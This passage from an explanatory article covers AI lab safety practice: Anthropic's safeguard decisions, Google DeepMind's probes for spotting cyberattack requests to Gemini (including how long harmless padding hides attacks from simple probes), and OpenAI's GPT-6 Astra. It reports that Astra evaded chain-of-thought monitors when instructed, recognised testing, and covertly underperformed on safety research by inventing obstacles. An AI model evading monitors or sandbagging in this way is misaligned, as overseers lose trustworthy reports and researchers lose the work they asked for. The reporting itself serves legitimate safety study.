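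Internal evidence has thus grown from one large study into a regular part of Anthropic's alignment assessments. But neither the Opus 4.5 card nor the Opus 4.6 card names a role for the interpretability team in the formal process for choosing safeguards. Other teams tested the models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, and the Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed their report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then chose the safeguards. Anthropic also wrote that none of the misaligned behaviour it found in Opus 4.6 was serious enough to affect its assessment of whether to deploy the model.

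### The probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has the best-documented tool in production. Kramár and colleagues studied how to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because people defending a computer system ask many of the same questions as people attacking one. Having a second language model about as capable as Gemini read every request could double the cost of serving users, while a probe would add far less.

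A simple linear probe averages its score over all the tokens in a request, so it can miss a short attack in a long text. If someone hides a malicious request of 100 tokens in 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the malicious request contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average. In Google DeepMind's tests, this kind of probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long texts.

The researchers' preferred design scores every stretch of ten tokens separately and keeps the highest result:

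score = max over *t* of (Σ *aⱼsⱼ* / Σ *aⱼ*)

The sums cover the ten tokens ending at position *t*. For each token, *sⱼ* is a score for how harmful it looks and *aⱼ* is the weight the probe gives it. Harmless text elsewhere can no longer dilute the signal, and the new probe missed only 3% of the long attacks. It also needed no long texts in training, a considerable saving because training another probe on them cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

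| Classifier | Overall error | False alarms on ordinary short requests | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long texts missed | Attacks spread over a conversation missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 6.2% | 1.1% | 14% | 99% | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred probe | 2.6% | 0.7% | 9% | 3% | 26% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.7% | 0.7% | 11% | 55% | 27% | 42% |
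| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 0.3% | 9% | 6% | 14% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 0.2% | 16% | 13% | 21% | 34% |

In calculating the overall error, the researchers count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because almost all real requests are harmless. The probe therefore has an overall error of only 2.6%, even though it missed about a quarter of the attacks that built up over a conversation and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story.

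Kramár and colleagues write in places that their probes beat the language models, but in their detailed results the preferred probe performs slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Elsewhere they call the performance "comparable", which is fairer. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, which is its main advantage.

Google can also combine the two methods. The probe clears requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and passes the rest to a language model. When the researchers sent 8% of requests to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone. Such a combination can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, so the ranking of the best methods could change with more data.

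The live probes in Gemini may differ from these experimental ones, so the table doesn't measure how well Google catches attackers today. Determined attackers can probably still get through, because the new designs did little to stop attacks that adapt to the defence.

Google's use of probes is strong evidence that the research matters to the company. Even with its low false-alarm rate, the preferred probe would wrongly flag about 7,000 of every million ordinary short requests, so the company has to decide how to handle them without annoying many customers. But the probes don't change Gemini's values or show whether a new version is ready for release. The team's research into which training examples give Gemini its safety-relevant properties could eventually do so, but there is no public sign yet that it has changed a released model.

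Anthropic may also be at this level. Google DeepMind's researchers built on work by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic on misuse probes that need little compute, and Anthropic could well be using similar probes on its own traffic.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI encountered some of the same problems as Anthropic when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* discusses evidence from alignment tests and monitoring of the model's chain of thought. Astra could evade the chain-of-thought monitors when researchers instructed it to, though the risk seemed largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

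OpenAI said in Astra's system card that the results showed the importance of developing ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. Interpretability is an obvious candidate, but it evidently wasn't ready to replace chain-of-thought monitoring. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that being able to monitor a model's chain of thought was a core part of the company's strategy against misalignment and "has no good substitute now", Transformer reported.

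Astra also recognised when it was being tested. Apollo Research, which had early access, warned that this made its results less useful. Anthropic had responded to the same problem a year earlier by steering Sonnet 4.5. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did anything similar with Astra before releasing it.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) described a more specific fault. Staff had noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they asked it to help with some safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when described as research into making AI more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

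The poorer work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. But Astra held back without disclosing it, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

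The before-and-after comparison that revealed the toxic persona had already given OpenAI's interpretability researchers a promising way to investigate the gap. They could compare copies of Astra saved before and after it appeared. It is unclear whether they did, so the missing explanation shows only that any internal investigation did not settle the question, not that the method failed.

The episode also does not count as a documented case of interpretability changing a model, because the main evidence for the fault was Astra's behaviour, which staff noticed and then measured by comparing its work on matched tasks. Goodfire's new job monitoring OpenAI's training runs could produce a stronger case, particularly if its researchers find a problem early enough for OpenAI to change the training.
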